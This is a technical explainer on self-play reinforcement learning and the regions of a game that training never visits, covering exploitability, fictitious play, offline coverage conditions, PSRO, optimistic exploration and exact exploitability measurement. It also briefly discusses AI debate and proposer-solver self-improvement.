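# What self-play training never visits, and the risk this poses for AI debate and self-improvement

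## How self-play chooses its own training data

Self-play trains an AI system by having it play games, or work through tasks, against current or past copies of itself and learn from the results. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The method goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games.

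Self-play is appealing largely because nobody has to collect expert games or build opponents of the right strength. The opponent gets better whenever the learner does. But the system's own play is then its only source of experience. If neither the system nor its copies ever enter a certain kind of position, training never tests whether the system can handle it. Researchers now use similar methods to train language models to argue against each other and to set themselves problems, so these gaps matter outside board games too.

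### The loop

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, uses an unusually simple version of the self-play loop. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop in full. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the final result. Training starts from random parameters and repeats four steps.

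1. Play. The same network chooses the moves for both sides. Before each move the program searches through 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that the search has so far tried little. The number of times the search visited each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from these.
2. Score. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
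3. Update. The program adjusts θ to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.
4. Repeat. The updated network plays the next games.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go against itself. Self-play systems differ in which version of the player generates the games. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the best player so far generated all the games, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of the games between them.

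Each update uses only positions that came up in play, and the network's own move probabilities largely determine which positions those are. If the network gives a good move a very low probability, the search explores it very little, the program seldom plays it, and the positions that follow it rarely appear in the next update. The low probability can persist because the network gets little data that would correct it.

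This dependence also arises outside games, in systems that learn by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the learner's outputs affect its later inputs, so after one mistake it may face observations quite unlike any in the expert's demonstrations, and errors compound. Self-play repairs part of that problem because the learner practises in the situations its errors lead to. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that has drifted close to the road edge and must steer back, a situation that is common in self-play and rare in logs of expert driving. But as the policy improves, it makes fewer errors and so gets less practice in recovering from them.

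Designers try to widen the range of states that self-play visits. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the search itself with improving the quality and diversity of the states that training covers. The choice of opponent also affects coverage. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), on a card game, hypothesises that a fixed, scripted opponent keeps steering play into the parts of the game that its script favours. Playing against a current copy of itself instead gives the learner an opponent that starts weak and gets stronger, while a pool of older copies gives broader but less targeted coverage.

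Self-play visits only a tiny fraction of the positions in a large game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) uses a figure of roughly 10^170 decision points for Go. Even at a generous 400 moves per game, 21 million games contain 8.4 billion positions, or about one in 10^160. Self-play still works because neural networks generalise from positions they have met to similar ones. A coverage gap, meaning a region that training visits rarely or never, is therefore not necessarily a weakness. The policy may play well there, but if it plays badly, it has had little or no reward to correct it.

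### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory can measure some of these weaknesses. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. The best response to a policy is the policy that does best against it when it stays fixed. Timbers and colleagues point out that once one side is frozen, meaning it no longer learns, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for a best response.

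A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two-player zero-sum games may have several equilibria, but all of them give the same average result, the value of the game. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average, whoever sits opposite, a property that *Student of Games* (2021) calls perfect defence. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of it:

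exploitability = value of the game − the policy's average result against a best response

The usual measure for a pair of policies, one for each side, is the average of their two shortfalls. This average is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per game. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, and the exploitability of the player's strategy is 1/4.

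The same flawed player averages 0 against an exact copy of itself. Every policy does in a symmetric zero-sum game, so an even score in self-play doesn't measure how good the policy is. A learner can still discover that paper earns more than rock against this opponent. But if it always switches to whatever beats its latest copy, it goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) note in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that even the simplest such cycle can be hard for naive self-play. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, against a league of opponents partly for this reason.

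Exploitability has limits as a measure. Calculating it exactly requires searching the entire game tree, which is infeasible in Go. It also measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the traditional definition covers only two-player zero-sum games.

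### Four kinds of unvisited region

Some situations arise only when an opponent plays in a way that the policy's copies would not. Self-play exposes a driving policy only to copies of itself (*CounterPlay*, 2026), and a driver who behaves unlike any of them can create traffic situations that were absent from training. Researchers have trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs by creating such unfamiliar positions. Measuring exploitability reveals this gap if the unusual play benefits the opponent, because a best response can use any moves.

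Exploitability misses bad play in unfamiliar positions if the opponent loses as much by reaching them as it gains there. If an opponent blunders away 5 points and the policy then plays badly and hands all 5 back, the opponent ends up no better off than under correct play, so exploitability stays at zero. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that even a Nash equilibrium allows this, because it guarantees only the value of the game, not a sensible reply to every mistake.

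Self-play also rarely visits situations that follow the policy's own mistakes. A good chess policy does not give away its queen, so it gets little practice at playing on without one. It may have met such positions in its early, random games, but later updates no longer train on them. Exploitability barely measures how badly the policy plays in these situations, because the calculation holds the policy fixed and no opponent can force a situation that depends on a move the policy never makes. As Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) explains, what a player plans to do at a point that play does not reach cannot affect anybody's payoff. If the policy makes the mistake once in a thousand games, whatever it loses afterwards counts towards exploitability for at most a thousandth of its size.

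The gap still matters whenever something outside the game pushes the policy off its usual path, such as a software fault or a person who takes over for one move. Game theorists have a stricter standard for such cases, called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. It requires each player to make every possible move with at least some small probability, called a tremble, and keeps only the equilibria that remain as that probability shrinks to zero. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) says the standard is meant to exclude equilibria that depend on unreasonable play off the equilibrium path. Kroer and colleagues write that the trembles guarantee that play visits the whole game tree.

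A policy can also have gaps in familiar situations, because there are strategies that neither side tries. For example, if two copies of a rock-paper-scissors player never choose scissors, both drift towards always playing paper, because paper beats rock. They then draw every game, so their rewards give no sign of a problem. But an opponent who always played scissors would win every game, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. An exact calculation finds this weakness because it compares all strategies, while a trained opponent finds it only if it tries scissors during training.

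Outside zero-sum games, even an exact calculation of what one player could gain by changing strategy alone may miss a better outcome. Suppose two partners receive 1 point each if both choose A, 2 points each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A pair that has settled on A is at a Nash equilibrium. Neither partner can gain by switching alone, so the calculation gives zero, though both would be better off at B.

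Finally, exploitability doesn't measure failures on problems that nobody poses. It is defined for a fixed game, including the starting positions or questions and how often each occurs. If a type of question never occurs, no opponent can lower the policy's score by exploiting its failure on that type. An evaluator could redefine the game so that the opponent picks the question, but would then be measuring exploitability in a different game.

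### Debate and self-set problems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the winner, and each system is rewarded for winning, so the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest argument the best way to win. In current experiments, the judge may be a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one policy writes both a solution and a critique of it, and a weaker, frozen model votes eight times on whether the solution wins. If six votes favour the solution, its side receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic's side receives 0.25.

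Irving and colleagues present debate as self-play, and a single debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments. In their example, about where to go on holiday, one side proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the exchange narrows to whether a passport will arrive in time, so beaches are never discussed. Following one path is harmless if strong debaters chose it because it was decisive, but not if neither debater has ever tried the argument that would have changed the verdict. Irving and colleagues also worry that two honest debaters may forget how to point out lies after meeting none for a while, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) accordingly makes its argument for safety depend on exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing high rewards from unexplored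 strategies. The choice of questions matters as well. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions from a particular distribution, so the definition does not cover questions outside it.

In proposer-solver training, a model also sets the problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a proposer generates problems, a solver trains on them, and the solver's current ability shapes what the proposer generates next. Checking the answers is the hard part, so early successes came in fields such as formal proof, where a program can do it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one language model for both roles and check its programming tasks with a Python interpreter. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always or never gets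 a task right, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight attempts at a task, the reward is 7/8 for one success but 0 for none.

What the solver practises thus depends on the proposer's tendencies and rewards. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the value of the whole loop depends on which tasks the proposer learns to generate. The reward rule can itself leave a gap in the training data. In the older scheme of asymmetric self-play, which *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts to language models, the proposer is rewarded when the solver fails. This encourages it to find the solver's weaknesses, but also to set impossible tasks. Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues use, a kind of problem that the solver never gets right brings the proposer no more reward than a trivial one, so the proposer has no incentive to keep setting it.

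## What must be visited for a guarantee to hold

Some forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proofs cover idealised learners that either find out how every action would have done in each round or are certain to try every action. A guarantee therefore applies to a trained system only if its training meets that condition, or nearly does.

### The average converges, but the latest policy may not

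Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, is one of the oldest of these methods. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's average strategy, which weights each action by the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose it. Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

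In fictitious play, the players' actions can keep changing even as their average strategies converge. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) describes two players in rock-paper-scissors who both repeat one action for a run of rounds, then switch to the action that beats it. Each run is one round longer than the last. The share of rounds each player spends on each action approaches one third, but a player frozen in the middle of a run would always play the same action, such as rock, and have an exploitability of 1.

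Convergence can also be very slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error of the average strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted this with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though ties between best responses play no part after the first round. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, Abernethy and colleagues then constructed a game in which the error shrinks as t^(−1/k), and they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their game with 76 actions per player has k = 8, so halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds.

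A broader family of results concerns regret. A player's regret after T rounds is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus what the player did earn. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per round tends to zero whatever the opponent does. When both players use such an algorithm in a zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to equilibrium, and the proof is short. The two players' actual earnings cancel, so adding their regrets and dividing by T leaves

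(regret₁ + regret₂) / T = player 1's best payoff against player 2's average + player 2's best payoff against player 1's average

The right-hand side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. Standard algorithms keep regret to the order of √T, so this sum shrinks as 1/√T.

This result also concerns the average of the strategies over training. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that under many standard algorithms, the latest strategies cycle or even behave chaotically in simple zero-sum games. AlphaZero-style training keeps the latest network, so a theorem about averages doesn't directly cover it. For a large class of games, Cai and colleagues address this problem by turning one learning process into another whose latest strategies are the averages of the first. In two-player zero-sum games, these latest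 strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of log(d)/T, where d is the number of actions.

That rate requires each player to learn, after every round, what all of its actions would have earned. Fictitious play needs the same information to compute its best responses. A reinforcement learner usually sees only the payoff of the action it took, which theorists call bandit feedback. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that with bandit feedback, the players' latest strategies cannot be guaranteed to converge faster than T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, whereas their average strategies can converge at T^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate and 100 times as many at the second. The latest strategies converge slowly because, as one player nears equilibrium, the other's actions can earn almost the same, which leaves little to learn from.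 Bandit learners must also keep trying every action, because they have no other way to estimate what it earns.

### Why data on the equilibrium is not enough

Once self-play has settled, most of its data come from equilibrium play. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, asked whether such data are enough to find the equilibrium. They studied offline learning, where the learner has a fixed log of past play and cannot collect more. A log that covers the best policy is enough when there is only one agent, but covering the equilibrium is not enough in a two-player zero-sum game. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) proved this at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*.

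A two-by-two game, cut down from the example that Zhong and colleagues use, is enough to see why. The numbers are payoffs to the row player, and the column player wants them low. The log shows a payoff of 0 at row 1, column 1, and 0 at row 2, column 2. Both of these games fit it:

| | Game A: column 1 | Game A: column 2 | Game B: column 1 | Game B: column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
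| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In game A, row 1 is better for the row player whatever the opponent does, and column 1 is better for the column player, so the equilibrium is row 1 against column 1. By the same reasoning, the equilibrium of game B is row 2 against column 2. Both games have value 0, and the log contains both equilibria.

The learner cannot tell the games apart, so it must use the same strategy in both. Suppose it plays row 1 with probability p.

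- In game A the best response is column 1. The row player gets 0·p − 1·(1 − p), a loss of 1 − p.
- In game B the best response is column 2. The row player gets −1·p + 0·(1 − p), a loss of p.

The losses add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Choosing p = 1/2 gives a loss of 1/2 in both games, and no other choice has a better worst case, even with a million more copies of the same two entries.

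The log lacks the payoffs that arise when one player leaves the equilibrium and the other stays. In game A, those are −1 at row 2, column 1, and 1 at row 1, column 2. With them, the learner could confirm that neither player gains by moving away from row 1, column 1, without needing the payoff at row 2, column 2. In general, the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other, a condition Cui and Du call unilateral concentration. If each player has 100 actions and the equilibrium involves no randomising, that means covering 199 of the 10,000 combinations.

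Cui and Du also prove that no weaker condition is enough. In their example, the log contains three of the four payoffs in a two-by-two game. The fourth is either 0 or 1, and its value determines which of two recorded pairs of actions is the equilibrium. However long the log is and whatever strategies the learner chooses, their exploitabilities add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two possible games.

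Coverage is also a matter of degree. Cui and Du give an algorithm whose error bound is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the amount of data and C measures how under-represented the relevant situations are. If some situation appears in the data a hundredth as often as it would in play between an equilibrium player and a deviating opponent, C is at least 100. The algorithm then needs at least a hundred times as much data to get the same error bound as when C = 1.

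This condition is hard to check in practice. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call it circular because one must already know the equilibrium to tell whether the data suffice to find it. They instead require coverage of one-sided departures from a known reference policy, and they penalise strategies for moving away from that policy. A developer can check this version, but the guarantee then concerns an equilibrium of the penalised game. Large games also make coverage difficult. According to *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is infeasible in such games to cover even one policy together with all one-sided departures from it.

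Unlike an offline learner, a self-play system can try row 2 against column 1. But if its copies never play that pair, its log lacks the same data, and the proof still applies to anything it computes from that log.

### Double oracle and PSRO

One response is to deliberately search for profitable deviations. The double oracle method, from 2003, builds up a small population of strategies and uses a procedure called an oracle to find best responses outside that population.

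1. Start with one or a few strategies for each player.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only strategies from the population.
3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's part of that equilibrium, searching all strategies in the full game.
4. Add the new strategies and return to step 2. Stop when neither player has a new best response.

When the method stops, neither player can gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game, so the result is an equilibrium of that game. The method must stop because the number of strategies is finite.

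In large games the strategies are too numerous to list. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a population of whole policies, typically neural networks. PSRO begins with a policy that acts at random. It estimates a payoff table by having the policies play one another, and uses the table to compute a mixture over the population. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture. The new policy joins the population, further matches fill in its row and column of the table, and the cycle repeats. The rule for computing the mixture can vary. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives repeated best response to the latest opponent, while weighting all past policies equally gives a form of fictitious play.

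A population that holds only rock and paper has the same gap as two players who never choose scissors. Its restricted game settles on paper, with an exploitability of 0 inside the population and 1 in the full game, where scissors is allowed. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) states the general relation, which here reads 1 = 0 + 1:

full exploitability = exploitability inside the population + extra gain from strategies outside it

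An exact double oracle finds scissors in its next search and then settles on playing each move a third of the time. PSRO uses reinforcement learning for that search, so if the learner never tries scissors, the process appears to have finished. The payoff table doesn't show the problem, because the second term depends entirely on strategies that the table omits.

The restricted equilibrium isn't even the safest mixture of the strategies already found. A mixture of two-thirds paper and one-third rock has an exploitability of 1/3, against 1 for pure paper. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a small game in which adding a strategy raises double oracle's total exploitability over both players from 2 to 4. Since developers usually stop PSRO early in large games, they may end up with something worse than they started with. The paper's method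 instead picks the mixture that does best against an unrestricted opponent. This lowers the total to 4/3 in the same small game, and with exact calculations, exploitability never rises from one round to the next. But finding that mixture takes information from outside the population.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that PSRO can fail without such information. For every rule that computes its mixture only from payoffs inside the population, there is a game of any chosen size in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy, even with exact best responses. Yet in some of these games, a rule that uses payoffs from the full game reaches equilibrium within a few rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) also constructs games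 in which double oracle takes exponentially many rounds. These are worst cases, and McAleer and colleagues report that double oracle stops early in many games.

Lanctot and colleagues noticed a related weakness. A policy trained only against equilibrium opponents cannot learn to handle parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore give every policy in the population a minimum probability of being chosen as the training opponent. This widens the range of opponents, but only among policies that PSRO has already found. For example, if PSRO has found rock and paper but not scissors, the change can bring rock back into training but cannot add scissors.

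### Optimistic exploration and its cost

Another approach, called optimism, gives the learner a reason to seek out situations it hasn't visited. Earlier proofs about self-play in games with many steps mostly relied on assumptions that made exploration unnecessary. Some assumed that either player could always reach every state, whatever the other did, and others assumed the learner had a simulator that could sample any action in any state. Bai and Jin (2020) used optimism to remove both assumptions in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*.

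Their algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of the payoff for each combination of actions in each state, and these estimates converge as data accumulate. One player plans with the high estimates and the other with the low ones, so each assumes the best for itself wherever data are scarce. The players then follow an equilibrium of the game defined by these estimates. This game is no longer zero-sum, because both players can expect to gain from the same unexplored move.

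In game A, suppose the players know only that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Each expects to gain 1 from either missing entry and 0 from the entries in the log. Row 1 against column 2 is then an equilibrium of the optimistic game. If they play it, the column player loses 1 and lowers its estimate for that entry. The only equilibrium left in the optimistic game is row 2 against column 1, the other missing entry, and after playing it they know the whole game.

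For a general game, the method needs on the order of H⁴S²AB/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of the game, S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions for the two players, and ε is the permitted error. Bai and Jin also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about H²S(A + B)/ε² samples. Both figures grow with the number of states, so neither is feasible for Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points. Neural networks train on far less data, but then these bounds don't guarantee the result. The algorithm must also repeatedly solve for equilibria that no known method can compute efficiently. Bai and Jin give a second algorithm that avoids this problem but has a somewhat worse bound on samples.

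Optimistic exploration can also waste practice on situations that competitive players would never reach. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which one player chooses a task and, for all but one of the tasks, the opponent can immediately end the game in a tie. A sensible opponent would do so whenever the task was worth completing, so practising these tasks gains nothing. Two optimistic players practise them anyway because each expects to benefit. Loftin and colleagues propose that each player instead explore with an optimistic best response to the strongest opposing strategy found so far. Their methods can need much less data because they leave out situations that the players could reach only by cooperating. This omission is harmless for finding an equilibrium, but less so if the trained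 policy may later face a partner, a careless opponent or a software fault.

### After a player's own mistake

Even perfect data would not guarantee that an equilibrium policy acts sensibly in every state. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 0, or continue and then choose between −1 and −10. A policy that stops is optimal even if it would choose −10 after continuing.

More coverage would not settle this, because Cui and Du's one-sided condition already requires data on both −1 and −10. Checking an equilibrium means checking what each player could get by leaving it. The data may therefore contain the right answer, but the definition of equilibrium gives the learner no reason to use it. Trembling-hand equilibrium does give a reason, because it assumes players occasionally make mistakes, but the reason is weak if those mistakes are rare.

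When one player makes a mistake, equilibrium only requires the opponent to reply well enough that the mistake gains nothing. Once both players have left the equilibrium, it doesn't constrain either of them. In Zhong and colleagues' three-by-three example, four of the nine payoffs arise only when both players have left, so they could take any value without affecting the equilibrium.

### More than two players

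With three or more players, reaching an equilibrium guarantees much less. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a majority vote in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, each gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1.

Self-play from scratch provides no information about whether future opponents will choose 0 or 1. If training settles on 0 and the policy then meets two players who always choose 1, it loses a point in every game, even though it is part of an exact equilibrium. This could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent.

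One-sided coverage does not include the damaging case either. To verify that everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, a learner needs data on four of the eight possible votes: the unanimous one and the three in which a single player switches. The vote in which both opponents choose 1 while the learner chooses 0 is not among them, because two players have switched. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that one-sided coverage is still necessary and sufficient for finding an equilibrium in general games. The learner may therefore know its own equilibrium perfectly but have no data on the opponents it will meet.

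Convergence results are also weaker outside two-player zero-sum games, where fictitious play does not always approach a Nash equilibrium. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) explains that no-regret learning in general games leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing to a different action in advance. This equilibrium may depend on the players coordinating as if they all followed a shared signal, and a policy loses that coordination when it is taken out of the group.

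Ge and colleagues consider a more modest guarantee: that a player in a symmetric game gets at least an equal share of the total payoff. They show that even this is impossible in the worst case unless the opponents all use the same strategy and change it only slowly, and the learner models their play. Self-play has nevertheless contributed to strong programs for six-player poker, four-player Mahjong and seven-player Diplomacy. Ge and colleagues observe that these systems have little theory behind them and often combine self-play with imitation of other players. Imitation supplies some of the evidence about future opponents that self-play lacks, but in Ge and colleagues' experiments even methods that started from imitation could fail to secure an equal share.

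## Measuring exploitability in games small enough to solve

In a small enough game, a program can calculate exactly what the best possible opponent would gain against a trained policy, including through moves that never came up in training. Researchers have used this calculation to check whether self-play needs a population of opponents. In larger games, they have to build or train an opponent to look for weaknesses, and the policy may still have weaknesses even if that opponent finds none.

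### Computing a best response exactly

The program holds one player's policy fixed and works backwards through every possible game. At each of the opponent's last decisions, it picks the action with the highest average payoff. It then does the same one decision earlier, keeping the later choices fixed, and continues until it reaches the start of the game. The payoff it computes there is what a best response earns.

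Hidden information complicates this because a poker player can't see whether the opponent holds an ace, and so must choose the same action in either case. Situations that look the same to a player form one information state. For each information state, the program weights the situations by how often chance and the fixed policy would produce them, and picks the single action that does best on average.

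Running the calculation against each player's policy in turn gives NashConv, the sum of what the two best responders could gain over the value of the game. The exploitability of the pair is half of this. Suppose a game is worth v to the first player. The trained first player averages 0.5 against a best response, and a best response averages 0.8 against the trained second player. Then

NashConv = (v − 0.5) + (0.8 − v) = 0.3

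and the exploitability is 0.15. Because v cancels out, nobody needs to have solved the game first.

Many earlier studies measured exploitability in Leduc Hold'em, a toy version of poker with 936 information states. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) made it practical to calculate exploitability exactly in five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe ("phantom") and 3×3 Hex ("dark") in which players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of a board. Some of these versions are "abrupt", meaning that a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. The program stores each game in a form about 1,000 times more compact than the full tree, and a calculation takes less than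 two minutes.

### Population methods against plain self-play

The belief that self-play needs a population comes largely from its tendency to cycle in games like rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief by comparing seven algorithms. NFSP is a neural version of fictitious play, PSRO builds a population by double oracle, and ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which reduces regret separately at each information state. PPO, PPG and MMD are general-purpose policy-gradient methods in which one network plays itself and training raises the probability of actions that earned more than expected. R-NaD is a more specialised method that DeepMind used for the board game Stratego.

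These policy-gradient methods do more than chase the latest opponent. MMD, for example, chooses the new policy π that maximises

average payoff − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, current policy)

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With ρ set to uniformly random play, the second term penalises the policy for becoming too predictable, and α sets the size of the penalty. The third term keeps each update small. PPO and PPG have similar features, including a bonus for randomness known as an entropy bonus.

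For each of the 35 pairs of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues ran 50 combinations of training settings three times each. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times from fresh random starts. That makes 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each lasting 10 million steps.

The three general-purpose policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER and PSRO were mostly much worse. The table gives PSRO's exploitability across its 50 combinations of settings and MMD's average payoff in direct matches against PSRO. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so an exploitability of 1 means a best response wins every game from either side.

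| Game | Information states | PSRO exploitability, best 10% of settings | PSRO exploitability, median | MMD's average payoff against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | – | – | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.72 or less | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.75 or less | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.79 or less | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.80 or less | 0.99 | 0.28 |

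MMD's approximate exploitability was around 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, though this measure can be too low. In Liar's Dice, MMD averaged 0.49 against PSRO, which means it won about three games in four, since every game has a winner.

Poor tuning may explain why earlier researchers got bad results from policy-gradient self-play. Exploitability depended heavily on the weight of the entropy bonus. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. A larger bonus keeps the policy sampling actions it might otherwise drop.

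Fictitious play converged slowly here too. Even with exact calculations, its exploitability in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe was still 0.29 after 512 rounds, while several forms of CFR were below 0.001. PSRO did worse when given twenty times as many practice games per new policy, probably because the fixed budget then allowed fewer policies.

The comparison is less decisive about populations themselves. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, which now has dozens of variants, and four of their five games are much alike. All the algorithms also seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps. Their versions of PSRO and NFSP learned best responses with DQN, an older algorithm, so some of the gap may come from the learner rather than the population. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected a similar problem with R-NaD. In *NashPG*, they kept its overall scheme but replaced its update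 rule with a standard policy gradient, and got exploitability as low as or lower than that of earlier methods on benchmark games.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) improved self-play without adding a population. Its method removes a source of noise in PPO by averaging over the actions a player might take next instead of relying on the one sampled. In three of the five games, it lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned policy-gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues improved PSRO, a population method, and tested it on smaller games such as Kuhn poker, Leduc and Goofspiel, a bidding card game.

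Self-play can therefore reach low exploitability in games of this size without a population, if it has enough randomness and small enough updates. A developer also can't assume that adding a population will close coverage gaps, because at least half of PSRO's settings produced policies that a best response beats almost every time. But exploitability doesn't measure whether a population helps a policy cope with unfamiliar partners or recover from its own mistakes.

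### Local best response in poker

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players choose their bet sizes, has around 10^160 decision points, far too many to calculate exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute called local best response, which needs far less computation. It plays ordinary hands against a frozen bot, with access to the bot's strategy, and takes three steps at each decision.

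1. Update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the bot might hold, using how likely the bot was to act as it did with each one.
2. Estimate the payoff of calling and of several bet sizes. The estimate allows for the bot folding immediately, and otherwise assumes that nobody bets again.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate, or fold if none is positive.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and local best response has a 60% chance of holding the better hand. Checking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 chips. If local best response bets 10, the bot folds 40% of the time, but it calls with stronger hands, so local best response wins only 50% of the time when called. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7 chips, so local best response bets.

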